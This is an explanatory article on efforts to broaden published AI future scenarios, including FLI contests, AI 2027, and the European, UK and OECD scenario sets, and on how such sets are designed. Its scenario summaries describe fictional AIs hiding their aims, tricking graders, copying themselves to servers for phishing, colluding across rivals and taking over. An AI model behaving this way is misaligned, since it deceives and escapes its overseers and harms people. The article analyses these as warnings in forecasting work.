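# Deliberate Efforts to Widen the Range of Published AI Futures

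## What these efforts are and what they try to correct

Several institutes, funders and individual writers have set out to add to the published stories of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might turn out. They think the existing stories are too few, too gloomy or too much alike. Their efforts include prize contests, commissioned reports, courses, a podcast and rewrites of other people's well-known stories. Most of this work dates from 2022 or later.

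In 2022 Mako Yass, a self-described "stray philosopher-designer" from Auckland, took first place in a contest for hopeful futures with a world called *To Light*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, ran the contest and later interviewed him for its podcast. In the 2045 he imagined, AI has designed a pill that greatly extends life and wipes out most human diseases.

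The other case is much darker. In April 2025 a writer called Yitzi posted *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a rewrite of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about a race to build superhuman AI. In Yitzi's version, a trade war leaves AI companies short of money, and then China invades Taiwan. Engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their own factory to keep China from taking it. New factories will take more than four years to build, so nobody can train much larger models, and by the end of 2027 AI progress is very slow. Yitzi warns that "optimistic" is partly a joke and that much of the timeline is "quite horrific".

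The stories about a cure for most diseases and the conquest of Taiwan both show readers a different future from the one they usually read about, and neither is presented as the most likely. FLI told its entrants that they did not need to describe the most probable future, and Yitzi says he does not think his timeline is the most likely path.

### Terms

Nearly all of this writing uses three technical ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Takeoff, which may be fast or slow, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend; a misaligned system pursues something else.

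A *scenario* is an account of events that could happen under stated assumptions. It carries no claim that the events will happen, although some scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, are meant to be accurate. A *worldbuild*, such as *To Light*, is a detailed, internally consistent account of an imagined future society, including its history, institutions and daily life.

A *counter-scenario* is a scenario written as an alternative to one that already dominates discussion. A *branch scenario* is a counter-scenario that keeps most of an existing story and changes a few named assumptions. Yitzi's timeline, for example, keeps most of the technical assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes the politics. A branch lets readers see where the two stories diverge and argue about that point alone.

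A *scenario set* is a group of scenarios published together because they differ in ways the publisher states. *Range* is how much scenarios differ from one another in their causes, speed, actors and places, as well as in how happily they end. Fifty stories in which the same American company builds AGI within two years have a narrow range, even if half of them end happily.

### *AI 2027*

The scenario that Yitzi rewrote is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of its models to speed up research on the next. China, short of chips, steals the model Agent-2 in February 2027. By March OpenBrain has a system that is better than the best human programmers, and by September it has Agent-4, whose copies together make a year's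 worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at tasks and did not distinguish being honest from appearing honest, and it plans to make its successor serve its own ends. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on, with its Chinese rival only months behind. The successor, Agent-5, wins the trust of the company and the US government and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI system that the two design together takes over. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 and locks its copies' shared memory, and humans keep control, but only through a small Oversight Committee. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50 per cent chance, were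 somewhat later.

How much later depends on the author. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Both have revised their figures several times since. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario for a general readership, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers take it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, which means there is about an 80% chance that events move more slowly.

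The gap between the most likely year and the median comes partly from the way people build a single storyline, as the AI Futures Project explained in its reply to Yitzi. Suppose that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have an illustrative 30 per cent chance of delaying AI, independently of one another. An author who always writes down the most likely next event leaves all three out, because each is less likely than not. But the chance that at least one of them delays AI is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, so the storyline omits a delay that will probably happen.

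Yitzi does the opposite and has all of the shocks happen. On the same figures, the probability of that is 0.3³, a little under 3 per cent. The true figure would be higher, since a war over Taiwan would presumably crash the markets too, but the scenario still covers only a small part of the possibilities. Neither story covers the middle ground, where one or two things go wrong and AI arrives some years late. This seems a good reason to want several scenarios even from forecasters one trusts, and at least one of the co-authors has written another. Romeo Dean, posting as romeo, spent three Sundays writing *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), which describes a later takeoff, and published the rough result partly to encourage others to do the same.

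### What the sponsors complain of

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page calls media depictions of the future "overwhelmingly dystopian", and the institute's overview of its later projects, *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, adds that positive visions are "in short supply". The contest's launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* (2022), argues that people who want to steer a technology need to know what they are aiming for, which requires first imagining the kinds of future they could plausibly have.

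FLI also had a motive that came from its own work. Its staff spend much of their time warning the public about catastrophe, and they feared that vivid warnings make people react to the possibility of disaster, whatever its probability, and turn against a technology altogether. They wanted to offer something positive and specific alongside the warnings. The launch post gives no count of films, novels or news stories to support "overwhelmingly", so that part of the case is only a plausible impression.

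The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technologies, criticizes a different body of writing, the discussion of AI futures itself. In August 2025 it released two commissioned scenarios under the name AI Pathways. In its announcement, it said the discussion tends to dwell on "a few high-profile trajectories", often with AGI, short timelines or centralized control, while other futures come up only in passing. The scenarios cover Tool AI, in which powerful AI stays controllable, is often narrow, and acts little on its own, and d/acc (decentralized, democratic, defensive acceleration), which means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power. In Foresight's view, people mention both often enough but rarely work out the practical detail, such as who would have to do what, by when, and at what cost.

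Alexander made his own complaint in July 2026, with politicians in mind. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that people cannot even picture "what AI going well could look like", so proposals to regulate a little more or a little less have no goal. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's attempt to supply one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that its main recommendation is a deal between the major powers for a verified slowdown. Thomas Larsen of the project told Axios that development would then take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

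These complaints call for different remedies, so anyone judging an effort should first ask which complaint it addresses. A long report for specialists won't counter the influence of dystopian films, however good it is. If nobody has worked out how a Tool AI economy would function, a cheerful film won't help much. A politician who needs a goal to work toward has little use for a world that is pleasant to read about but has no route leading to it.

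### More hopeful and more varied

Sponsors also tend to conflate two aims. One is to make published AI futures more hopeful, which only requires more stories that end well. The other is to make them more varied in their causes, speeds, actors and places, however they end. FLI mainly objects to the lack of hope. Foresight objects at least as much to the lack of variety, though it also presents its scenarios as positive futures.

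The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* adds hope but very little variety. It was written after the race ending, to show a more hopeful outcome "starting from roughly the same premises", and it has the same company, the same two rival governments and, until the autumn of 2027, the same events month by month. Yitzi's scenario is grim, with a depression, a conquered Taiwan and, at the end, only "cautious optimism" about a possible treaty. But it introduces causes that play no part in *AI 2027* and changes how fast AI advances. A reader who knew only the race ending would learn more about the range of possible futures from Yitzi's scenario than from the slowdown ending.

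Asking writers for hopeful futures may even reduce variety. A commenter under FLI's launch post argued that how well the future goes depends heavily on things nobody chooses, such as the speed of takeoff, the difficulty of alignment and whether small accidents give warning before a large one. Writers who must reach a happy ending will be tempted to assume that all of these turn out conveniently. The commenter compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID, in which the virus would have been less infectious and less deadly than it was, and masks more effective. Governments that planned from such stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too mild to stop the disease.

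The commenter was worried about realism, but the same habit would also make the stories resemble one another, since every author would choose the same easy settings. The commenter sensibly advised contestants to start from a realistic world and steer it to a good state through actions, however difficult. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had a related doubt about the slowdown ending, in which he found "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" (MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, 2025). He does not object to exercises in hope and has written one himself, but he wants authors to label them.

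It is harder to say how strong this effect is in practice. FLI's contest required every entry to have a good ending, yet some of the winners differ a great deal on who holds power. The podcast episode *Imagine: What if global challenges led to a more centralized world?* presents a world with a single advanced AI system for everybody. Another episode presents nations with no fixed territory, in a world imagined from the position of low-income countries under pressure from climate change. A compulsory happy ending therefore leaves room for variety elsewhere, though the contest limited that room by also fixing the year and a balance of power between the US, the EU and China for every entrant.

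### The main efforts

The table lists the main efforts by date. Most of the entries for FLI and Foresight projects follow FLI's overview, which lists several of Foresight's events as FLI's own projects. *AI 2027* is included because it asked readers to write competing scenarios, with prizes planned for the best. A dash marks a sponsor or sum that the announcements don't give.

| Date | Effort | Sponsor | Type | Money | Output |
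|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Augmented Intelligence Summit | – | Worldbuilding event | – | Ideas behind several FLI policy initiatives |
| 2022 | Worldbuilding Competition | FLI | Contest for worldbuilds | Up to $100,000 in prizes | 144 teams from 44 countries; 20 finalists |
| October 2022 | BlueSky Screenwriting Competition | FLI | Contest for scripts | – | Pilot scripts set in a positive future |
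| From 2023 | *Imagine A World* | FLI | Podcast | – | Interviews about eight winning worlds |
| February 2024 | Foresight Hackathon | Foresight, FLI | Two-day workshop | – | Institutions for near-term AI scenarios |
| February 2025 | Foresight Worldbuilding Course | Foresight, FLI | Course | – | Learners' own scenarios for 2035 |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* and its call for alternatives | AI Futures Project | Scenario with two endings | "Thousands" in planned prizes | The scenario, its research supplements and an open invitation |
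| April 2025 | *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* | – (Yitzi) | Branch scenario | – | One timeline, 2025 to 2027 |
| August 2025 | AI Pathways | Foresight | Scenario set | $5,000 for comments on forecasting questions | Two reports: Tool AI and d/acc |
| August 2025 | *Tomorrow's AI* | FLI | Scenario set | – | 13 interactive scenarios, good and bad |
| November 2025 | *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | – (Romeo Dean) | Scenario with a later takeoff | – | One scenario |
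| July 2026 | Plan A | AI Futures Project | Hopeful scenario and policy plan | – | Year-by-year account to 2040, with over a dozen supplements |

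## Building a set of scenarios that differ by design

A branch scenario such as Yitzi's inherits most of the assumptions of the story it branches from, including those nobody thought to question. A sponsor who wants more range can instead decide how the scenarios should differ before anyone writes them. Morphological analysis is a standard planning procedure for doing this, and it produced at least two recent sets of AI scenarios.

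### The four steps of morphological analysis

The designer first lists the main uncertainties, which are things that would greatly change the outcome and that nobody can settle in advance. The list can come from reading, a workshop or a survey. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024) describes a survey of 131 possible benefits, risks and solutions, which OECD staff planned to develop into scenarios. A list that long is too unwieldy for the next step, so the designer has to cut it to about ten items or fewer.

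Each uncertainty then gets a few possible values, such as yes and no for "Does AI learn to do AI research?" Choosing one value for each uncertainty gives a combination, which serves as the outline of a scenario. The number of combinations is the product of the number of values for each uncertainty, so it grows quickly as uncertainties are added. Nine yes-or-no uncertainties give 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

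Many of the 512 combinations will make no sense, and in the third step the designer removes them. The designer can find them by checking whether each pair of values can be true together, instead of reading all 512 combinations. Nine yes-or-no uncertainties have only 144 such pairs, and each pair that fails the test rules out a quarter of all the combinations.

The last step in building the set is to choose a handful of the surviving combinations that differ widely from one another. The simplest measure of difference is the number of uncertainties on which two combinations have different values. Two that differ on only one of nine uncertainties will read like the same story with one detail changed, and a small set has little room for near-duplicates. Writers then turn the chosen combinations into scenarios with dates, people and events.

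### Six questions and 18 answers

The same idea works for comparing scenarios that other people have written. Six questions cover most of the differences between published AI futures, and three possible answers to each are enough for a rough comparison.

| Coding question | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable does AI become? | Useful, but needs supervision | About as able as people | Far beyond people |
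| How fast? | Progress stalls | Progress stays steady | AI speeds up its own development |
| Who controls it? | Companies | Governments | Anyone who wants it |
| What keeps it safe, or fails to? | AI is too weak to do great harm | Safeguards work | Safeguards fail or are missing |
| Where is the story set? | Mainly the US | The US and China | Mainly elsewhere |
| How does it end? | Well | Mixed | Disaster |

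Six questions with three possible answers each give 18 answers and 3⁶, or 729, combinations. A single scenario gives one answer to each question, so it covers six of the 18. A second ending that changes only what keeps AI safe and how the story ends, as *AI 2027* roughly does, adds two more, leaving ten uncovered.

A third ending to the same story, this time mixed, would raise the count from eight to nine. A scenario designed to differ could add six new answers, one for each question. In one such scenario, AI improves steadily but never works well without supervision. Anyone can download it, and small firms in India and Brazil adapt it to local trades. It is too weak to do great harm, but many clerks lose their jobs to it, so the ending is mixed. This scenario would bring the count to 14, and a fourth could add the last four. Someone starting from scratch could cover all 18 answers with three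 scenarios that have none in common.

The count is a quick test for sameness, but it gives every answer equal weight. Moving a story from California to Brazil adds one to the count, and so does changing its ending from extinction to a golden age. Most readers would consider the change of ending far bigger, but a Brazilian ministry might disagree.

Counting combinations of answers also rewards combinations that nobody believes. A designer eager to cover more answers could write a story in which AI is far more capable than people yet too weak to do great harm. Designers therefore have to remove such combinations before they count the rest.

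A less obvious fault is that the count doesn't show which answers appear together. The 18 answers form 135 pairs in which the two answers come from different questions, and each scenario contains 15 of them. Three scenarios can therefore cover all 18 answers but only 45 pairs, and covering all 135 would take at least nine scenarios. Pairs matter because many real disputes are about them. Whether AI that anyone can download is also safe, for example, is a question about both control and safety. If such AI ends in disaster in every scenario of a set, readers will absorb the idea that it is unsafe without seeing an argument for it.

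### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The most detailed public record of the procedure comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. *Advanced AI*, by four of its researchers (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025), presents five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings. The Centre explained separately how it developed the scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025.

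The team says it started from 25 parameters, its word for uncertainties, although its published tables list 22. It narrowed them to nine by first looking for parameters that would change large policy or investment decisions, then dropping those that mainly act through other parameters or mainly follow from them. It dropped a Chinese seizure of Taiwan because that would matter through its effects on chip supplies and the arms race, and it dropped job losses because they follow from what AI can do.

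Four of the nine concern the technology:

- whether AI agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps;
- whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster;
- whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse;
- whether anyone knows how to align systems too capable for people to check.

Three variables describe the competitors: whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, whether any single developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, and whether the public can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The last two are political: whether Washington and Beijing have both launched huge projects to beat each other, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, China and the EU, have agreed to a binding limit on AI development. Because most of the variables have numerical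 thresholds, anyone can check later which values came true.

All nine are yes-or-no, which gives the 512 combinations. The Centre for Future Generations published four of its rules for eliminating combinations, and those four alone leave 210. One rule removed worlds where governments start an all-out race over AI that cannot speed up research, because the team thought governments would not do this. The team also removed worlds with powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the list had to stay short. It removed worlds where alignment is unsolved but AI does not automate research, because it considered unsolved alignment less worrying there. Finally, it removed worlds with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, unless a treaty exists. These two conditions contradict each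 other if the front-runner is American, but a Chinese company a year ahead of everybody would arguably satisfy both, and no ending in the set includes such a company.

A set of scenarios can easily lose range at this step. The team dropped a future with powerful open models and little misuse, partly for lack of space, although it is the kind of possibility that Foresight says is neglected. The team picked about ten groups from the remaining combinations by discussing which futures were essential for a policymaker.

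Twenty outside experts then commented, in writing and in online sessions held mainly in November 2024. The Centre invited academics, officials and people from civil society, but excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. Some of their comments changed the plots. The first draft of Arms Race assumed rivalry would lead to acute conflict. Reviewers thought states might settle into a long, tense balance instead, so the Centre wrote an ending for each. The Centre also revised an ending of Take-off to spread AI development across more countries, after DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released strong open models.

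The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* prints the stories in full. They all begin in mid-2025, and most end between 2028 and 2032.

In **Plateau**, AI runs short of good training data, agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. In the ending *A bright winter*, one last giant training run disappoints and AI shares crash, but cheap, modest AI spreads into daily life. In *Decentralised mayhem*, the same run succeeds, and a rival releases a similar agent for anyone to download. By December 2027, a research collective has broken that agent's guardrails, which sets off a wave of automated hacking.

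In **Big AI**, agents can do several hours of work with guidance. Five American firms dominate, and in 2027 the US government effectively bans the release of large open models. In *The agent economy*, Europe builds a competitive model of its own, so dissatisfied customers can switch. In *Silicon blackmail*, Europe cannot catch up, and American firms begin suspending services there during a dispute over regulation.

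The turning point in **Diplomacy** is a fairly small crime in 2027, when an agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly by phishing and emptying cryptocurrency wallets. This alarms governments, and in 2029 the US and China agree to stop companies from releasing more capable models. In *Licensed utopia*, researchers learn to detect deception inside AI systems, and a treaty then lets licensed firms build advanced AI under inspection. In *Unstable pause*, alignment research falls behind, and both powers start limited pilots that their generals treat as a sprint.

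In **Arms Race**, the US government brings the three leading American labs into a secret project, and China steals model weights, the files that make up a trained AI. China then acts against Taiwan. In *Hot war*, China invades, automated command systems fire back within seconds, and the conflict stops just short of nuclear war. In *Multipolar world*, a blockade and a nuclear standoff end in a truce that foreign inspectors struggle to verify.

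**Take-off** is closest to *AI 2027*. AI runs most of its own development by 2028 and whole organizations by 2030. In *The cognitive revolution*, the systems remain mostly benign, and people enjoy abundance with little control over it. In *Loss of control*, the systems have been hiding their aims. In 2032 they have dozens of leaders assassinated within a day and then build a joint successor. By 2196 only 220 million people are left, living in comfortable enclaves.

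The table codes the five on the six questions. Some cells are a matter of judgement, and another reader would change a few.

| Scenario | Capability | Speed | Control | Safety | Setting | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Needs supervision | Stalls | Anyone | *Winter*: AI too weak; *Mayhem*: safeguards fail | US | Well / mixed |
| Big AI | Needs supervision | Steady | Companies | Safeguards work | US | Mixed / mixed |
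| Diplomacy | *Utopia*: far beyond people; *Pause*: about as able | Self-accelerating | Governments | *Utopia*: safeguards work; *Pause*: they lag behind | US and China | Well / mixed |
| Arms Race | About as able as people | Self-accelerating | Governments | *War*: missing; *Multipolar*: inspections hold | US and China | Disaster / mixed |
| Take-off | Far beyond people | Self-accelerating | Companies | Missing | US and China | Well / disaster |

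The ten endings cover 17 of the 18 answers, while *AI 2027* covers eight. The missing answer is a story set mainly outside the US and China. Europe appears in all five scenarios and becomes a third power in *Multipolar world*, but it mostly reacts to Washington. That is a little odd in a set written for Europeans, unless the team expects Europe to play that role.

The ten endings cover the pairs less well, containing only 77 of the 135. In every scenario where AI reaches human ability, it does so by speeding up its own development, and the story is about the US and China. No scenario shows AI becoming that capable at a steady pace, with people adjusting along the way.

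The exercise also shows the limits of the questions. Both Big AI endings get the same answers, although a European official would care a great deal whether there was another supplier to turn to. Take-off ends with the AI systems in charge, which fits none of the three answers on control. Its happy ending has a different weakness. Developers neglect safety in both versions, but the AI turns out friendly in one, and nothing earlier in the story explains why. The commenter under FLI's launch post warned about this kind of convenient luck.

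Readers may still sort the two endings of each scenario into optimistic and pessimistic, as Wolf (2025) did in *Advanced AI Futures*, a short summary of the set. That works for Take-off but not very well for Big AI, where each ending has plenty of winners and losers.

The Centre for Future Generations concludes from its five scenarios that rapid transformation lies ahead "regardless of specific AI capabilities assumed". But one team wrote all five, so their agreement may only reflect an assumption that the team never varied. Even in *A bright winter*, the quietest of them, AI assistants attract tens of millions of users and several AI companies collapse.

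The Centre for Future Generations later won $30,000 from ACX Grants, the grant program associated with Astral Codex Ten. *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, the Centre's funding pitch and final report, shows that the money paid for follow-up work, not for writing the original scenarios. The Centre received €25,613 after fees and spent all but about €600 on a foresight analyst's salary from January to April 2026. This gives sponsors a useful price for four months of most of one person's time. The team updated the scenarios, worked on a dashboard linking them to real-world indicators, and briefed officials from the European Commission, member states and international organizations. It also tested more than 40 policy options against the five scenarios and published the 20 that did well in all of them.

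The pitch was that several scenarios let officials prepare for different outcomes without "betting on just one future", and that the EU was then setting its agenda for 2025 to 2029. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, the work now continues at Arq, a separate organization.

### Official sets from Britain and the OECD

The UK's Government Office for Science had earlier used a smaller grid. It prepared its first set of scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and released it in 2025. The scenarios rest on five uncertainties: how capable AI is, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how far countries cooperate. Each has two extremes, which makes 32 combinations. Checking the outcomes against one another left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, according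 to the set's successor, *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026).

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty, so readers can check how much the chosen scenarios differ. Adding up the differences between two scenarios' scores gives a distance from 0 to 20. The farthest apart, a world of powerful, unpredictable open models and one in which AI disappoints investors, differ by 13. Two other pairs differ by only 5. A bigger problem is that the two scenarios with wide access score 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with narrow access score 4 or 5. A reader could easily conclude that open AI is dangerous and closed AI is safe, but the set never tests this by pairing wide access with high safety or narrow access with low safety. No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation.

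Officials wanted to use the scenarios to test policies, so the office also left out any new action by the British government. Most of its experts thought a good outcome would need such action, so the office deliberately included no future that was "largely benign or favourable". It then had a research company show the five scenarios to members of the public, who found risks easier to imagine than opportunities. Because all five scenarios were designed to be difficult, we can learn little from this about how people would respond to a good one.

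The 2026 set still leaves out British policy but includes a largely favourable future. The Government Office for Science says it added this scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a better balance of risks and opportunities. In it, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear and allied countries agree on safety standards. Leaving out British policy therefore did not require every scenario to be grim. AI in Augmented Growth also reaches roughly human ability through continued progress without runaway acceleration, the combination missing from the Centre's set.

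The other four are Slow Burn, in which progress slows and little goes badly wrong; Open Frontier, in which progress also slows but open models cause serious harm; Transformation Economy, in which mostly safe AI displaces large numbers of office workers; and Take-Off, in which misaligned systems gain control over critical infrastructure. Take-Off breaks the old link between closed AI and safety, because a few developers control AI but security is poor. Open Frontier still pairs open access with weak security, scoring 5 for access and only 2 for security. The office also separated job displacement from adoption as a sixth uncertainty, so the new set can include two scenarios in which AI is widely used but has very different effects on employment.

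The OECD's set has a narrower purpose. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) gives four scenarios for how far AI might advance or slow down by the end of the decade. These range from stalled to accelerated progress, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, a web page that also presents the paper. The page describes the paper as drawing on the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability and contributing to the International AI Safety Report 2026. The set mainly varies the answers to the first two coding questions, so it suits someone who needs a technical baseline. An OECD expert group covered the politics in a separate exercise, describing desirable and undesirable futures and looking for ways to reach the first and avoid the second (OECD, 2024).

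### The Future of Life Institute's sets of 2017 and 2025

Scenarios can be varied without a grid. FLI took its first set from *Life 3.0*, a book by its co-founder Max Tegmark. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes the book's 12 futures in about a sentence each, and they are much stranger than the scenarios above. In one, an AI nudges the world toward human happiness while hiding so well that many people doubt it exists. In another, an AI prevents anyone from building a second superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can. In others, AIs replace humanity so gracefully that people regard them as worthy children, or an all-powerful AI keeps a few humans who feel like zoo animals. Three of the futures never reach superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans the research, society returns to a pre-technological life, or people wipe themselves out by other means.

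This list varies more in who is in charge than either the Centre's set or the British ones, and covering that variation would take many more than three answers. But the summaries leave out how quickly any of it happens and where. They describe end states, and a scenario in the sense used here also needs a course of events. A policymaker could say which of the 12 she would like to live in but would have little idea what to do next. FLI wanted to hear that kind of preference, and Conn sent readers to a companion website to say what future with AI they wanted. The article gives no results, so readers can't tell from it whether the list changed anyone's mind.

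*Tomorrow's AI* (August 2025) returns to the medium term, with 13 scenarios on an illustrated scrolling website. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes them as research-backed, and readers again choose which paths they think humanity should pursue. Thirteen scenarios can cover all 135 pairs if a designer selects them to do so, but in its description FLI mentions only one difference among them, whether AI changes the world "for better or worse". A sponsor who wants credit for covering a wide range of futures should also publish the grid, as the Centre and the British office did, so that outsiders can find the gaps.

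### Who decides what is plausible

The Centre for Future Generations and the British office set requirements for the content of their stories but were much looser about who took part. The Centre says it sought experts from varied regions and backgrounds, but its firmest rule was to exclude industry. It thanks Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, for contributing several experts, but none of the 18 people it names is from there. The list is missing two names, which may be part of the explanation.

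Several of these projects also involved the same people. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* advised the Centre, as did Hobbs and Docherty, who wrote the OECD paper, and three people from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank with its own AI scenarios. This overlap isn't improper in a small field, and it probably improved the advice. But it makes the sets of scenarios less independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

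Who builds the scenarios matters most when they decide which combinations to strike out as implausible. The Centre acknowledges that such judgements vary with the person making them. Reviewers who doubted that an arms race must end in war produced a new ending, a small example of different people changing a story. A sponsor could test how much judgements vary, at little cost, by giving the same grid to two panels, say one in Brussels and one in Nairobi, and comparing what each strikes out. If only one panel strikes out a combination, the sponsor should reconsider it before removing it.

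Among these sponsors, the Future of Life Institute came closest to recruiting by background when it published two articles in 2024, one giving a Hindu perspective on AI and one on Jewish AI ethics. Both are essays on values, not scenarios. The Hindu article includes "spiritual evolution" in its idea of a good future, a goal absent from all the endings above. The happy endings in the official and think-tank sets are mostly about growth, health, leisure and safety. Authors from different backgrounds might therefore change what counts as a good ending even if they kept the rest of the plot, though two articles are too few to establish this.

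### Does equal space imply equal likelihood?

Five scenarios of similar length are not meant to be read as equally likely, though a reader may assume that each has about a one-in-five chance. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and think about the decisions leading there. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its report and adds that the real future will mix elements of all five scenarios. Because the scenarios can mix, their likelihoods need not add up to 100 per cent.

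This reply is partly fair, but users still have to weigh the scenarios. The Centre looked for policies that perform well in all five, so it would reject a policy that is excellent in four and poor in the fifth, whether the fifth has a 30 per cent chance or a 1 per cent chance. That may be reasonable if the fifth is Take-off, where a mistake could be irreversible, but it makes less sense if the fifth is a mild scenario that hardly anybody expects.

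Both sets include a scenario in which AI progress slows, but the newer set puts the slowdown later. In the Centre's Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026. In Slow Burn, the British office's slow scenario, the slowdown comes after 2028. The office, writing in June 2026, cites measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, which show frontier models completing software tasks that take people about 12 hours, with a success rate of around half. These measurements cover only software tasks, but they don't look like a plateau. Without likelihoods, a reader cannot tell whether the authors also think slow progress has become less probable.

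Attaching a probability to each detailed scenario is hard because the number would either be tiny or refer to something broader than the scenario. Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent sure of the right answer to each of the Centre's nine yes-or-no parameters, and that the nine are independent. The most likely combination then has a probability of 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent. Once the writer adds Nova, the $140,000 and a summit in Washington, the probability of that exact story is practically zero.

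It is better to assign probabilities to the forks. A sponsor could ask forecasters for the chance that progress stalls, stays steady or accelerates, with the three totalling 100 per cent, and then for the chance of a treaty if it accelerates. If they gave acceleration 50 per cent and a treaty in that case 20 per cent, worlds like Diplomacy would get 10 per cent. Readers who disagreed with that figure could see which of the two estimates they disputed. The sponsor would need to date the figures and leave some probability for futures that resemble none of the scenarios.

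Some publishers already give partial guidance on which scenarios to prioritize. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook covering the next 36 months, weighs three projections of AI progress against each other and updates its assessment as news comes in. AI tools monitor for signals, and human experts review the results. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which grew out of a day-long exercise with the Canadian government in spring 2025, ranks its scenarios in words. It urges governments to deal first with the most challenging ones, partly because of their "increasing plausibility".

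Giving probabilities has a drawback for the sponsors discussed here, because the futures they want to add are often ones that most forecasters think unlikely. A busy reader may skip a scenario marked 5 per cent. But if no figure is given, the reader may assume 20 per cent, which seems a worse mistake for anyone using a set to make decisions. A sponsor can make readers less likely to skip the scenario by stating, beside the figure, how much would be at stake if it happened.

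## Writing the rules of a contest for hopeful futures

A think tank that writes its own scenarios can decide how they will differ, but a contest organizer can steer the entries only through the rules, the judging and the prizes. FLI's 2022 Worldbuilding Competition is a useful case because FLI gave reasons for its rules and critics argued with the organizers in public. The critics included Daniel Kokotajlo, who published *AI 2027* three years later.

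FLI wanted to encourage people to think more positively about the future and to find ideas for its own policy work and projects. It also wanted collaborators from outside its usual network, particularly creative people, and better material for its public messages. A story that is harmless as entertainment may still be a poor guide to policy, so finding ideas for policy and material for public messages set a higher standard than encouraging positive thinking.

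The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had some reason to expect usable ideas from the contest. In 2019, 40 or 50 people at its Augmented Intelligence Summit wrote stories and role-played people in a future world, under ground rules much like the contest's. In the FLI podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre, who works at FLI, said one result was the idea of AI assistants with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the user's interest like the one a lawyer owes a client. He said the idea had led to two published papers.

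### What entrants had to send in

The contest opened on 1 January 2022 and closed on 15 April. Every entry needed four parts, which had to agree with one another.

The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for each year. FLI marked entries down if they covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified them if they covered fewer than ten.

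The second part was two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words each, both about a day in somebody's life in 2045. Aguirre argued that the concrete detail in stories raises questions that general discussion misses. An author who puts a character in a self-driving car has to decide who owns the car, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on her.

Entrants also had to answer 14 prompts, in under 250 words each, except for one with a limit of 500. The prompts were:

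- how AGI has stayed safe and under control so far;
- whether one AI system, a few or many are the most powerful;
- how the world avoided AI arms races and wars;
- who makes national decisions in the US, the EU and China, and how AI has changed that (the 500-word question);
- whether wealth is more or less equally spread than in 2022;
- a major problem that AI has solved;
- an important new social institution;
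- an important new technology other than AI;
- changes in how countries govern new technologies;
- how AI has transformed one sector of the entrant's choice;
- the life expectancy of the richest 1 per cent and the poorest 20 per cent;
- which human rights the US respects better than in 2022, and which it respects worse;
- the same for a second country;
- how people are finding fulfilment.

The human rights prompts are especially well designed because they cover what has become worse as well as what has improved, which makes a flawless utopia harder to write. But no prompt covers how hard alignment turned out to be, or how likely the author thinks the story is. An entrant could explain the safety of AGI by saying it was easy to achieve, and nothing in the prompts would expose that as an assumption.

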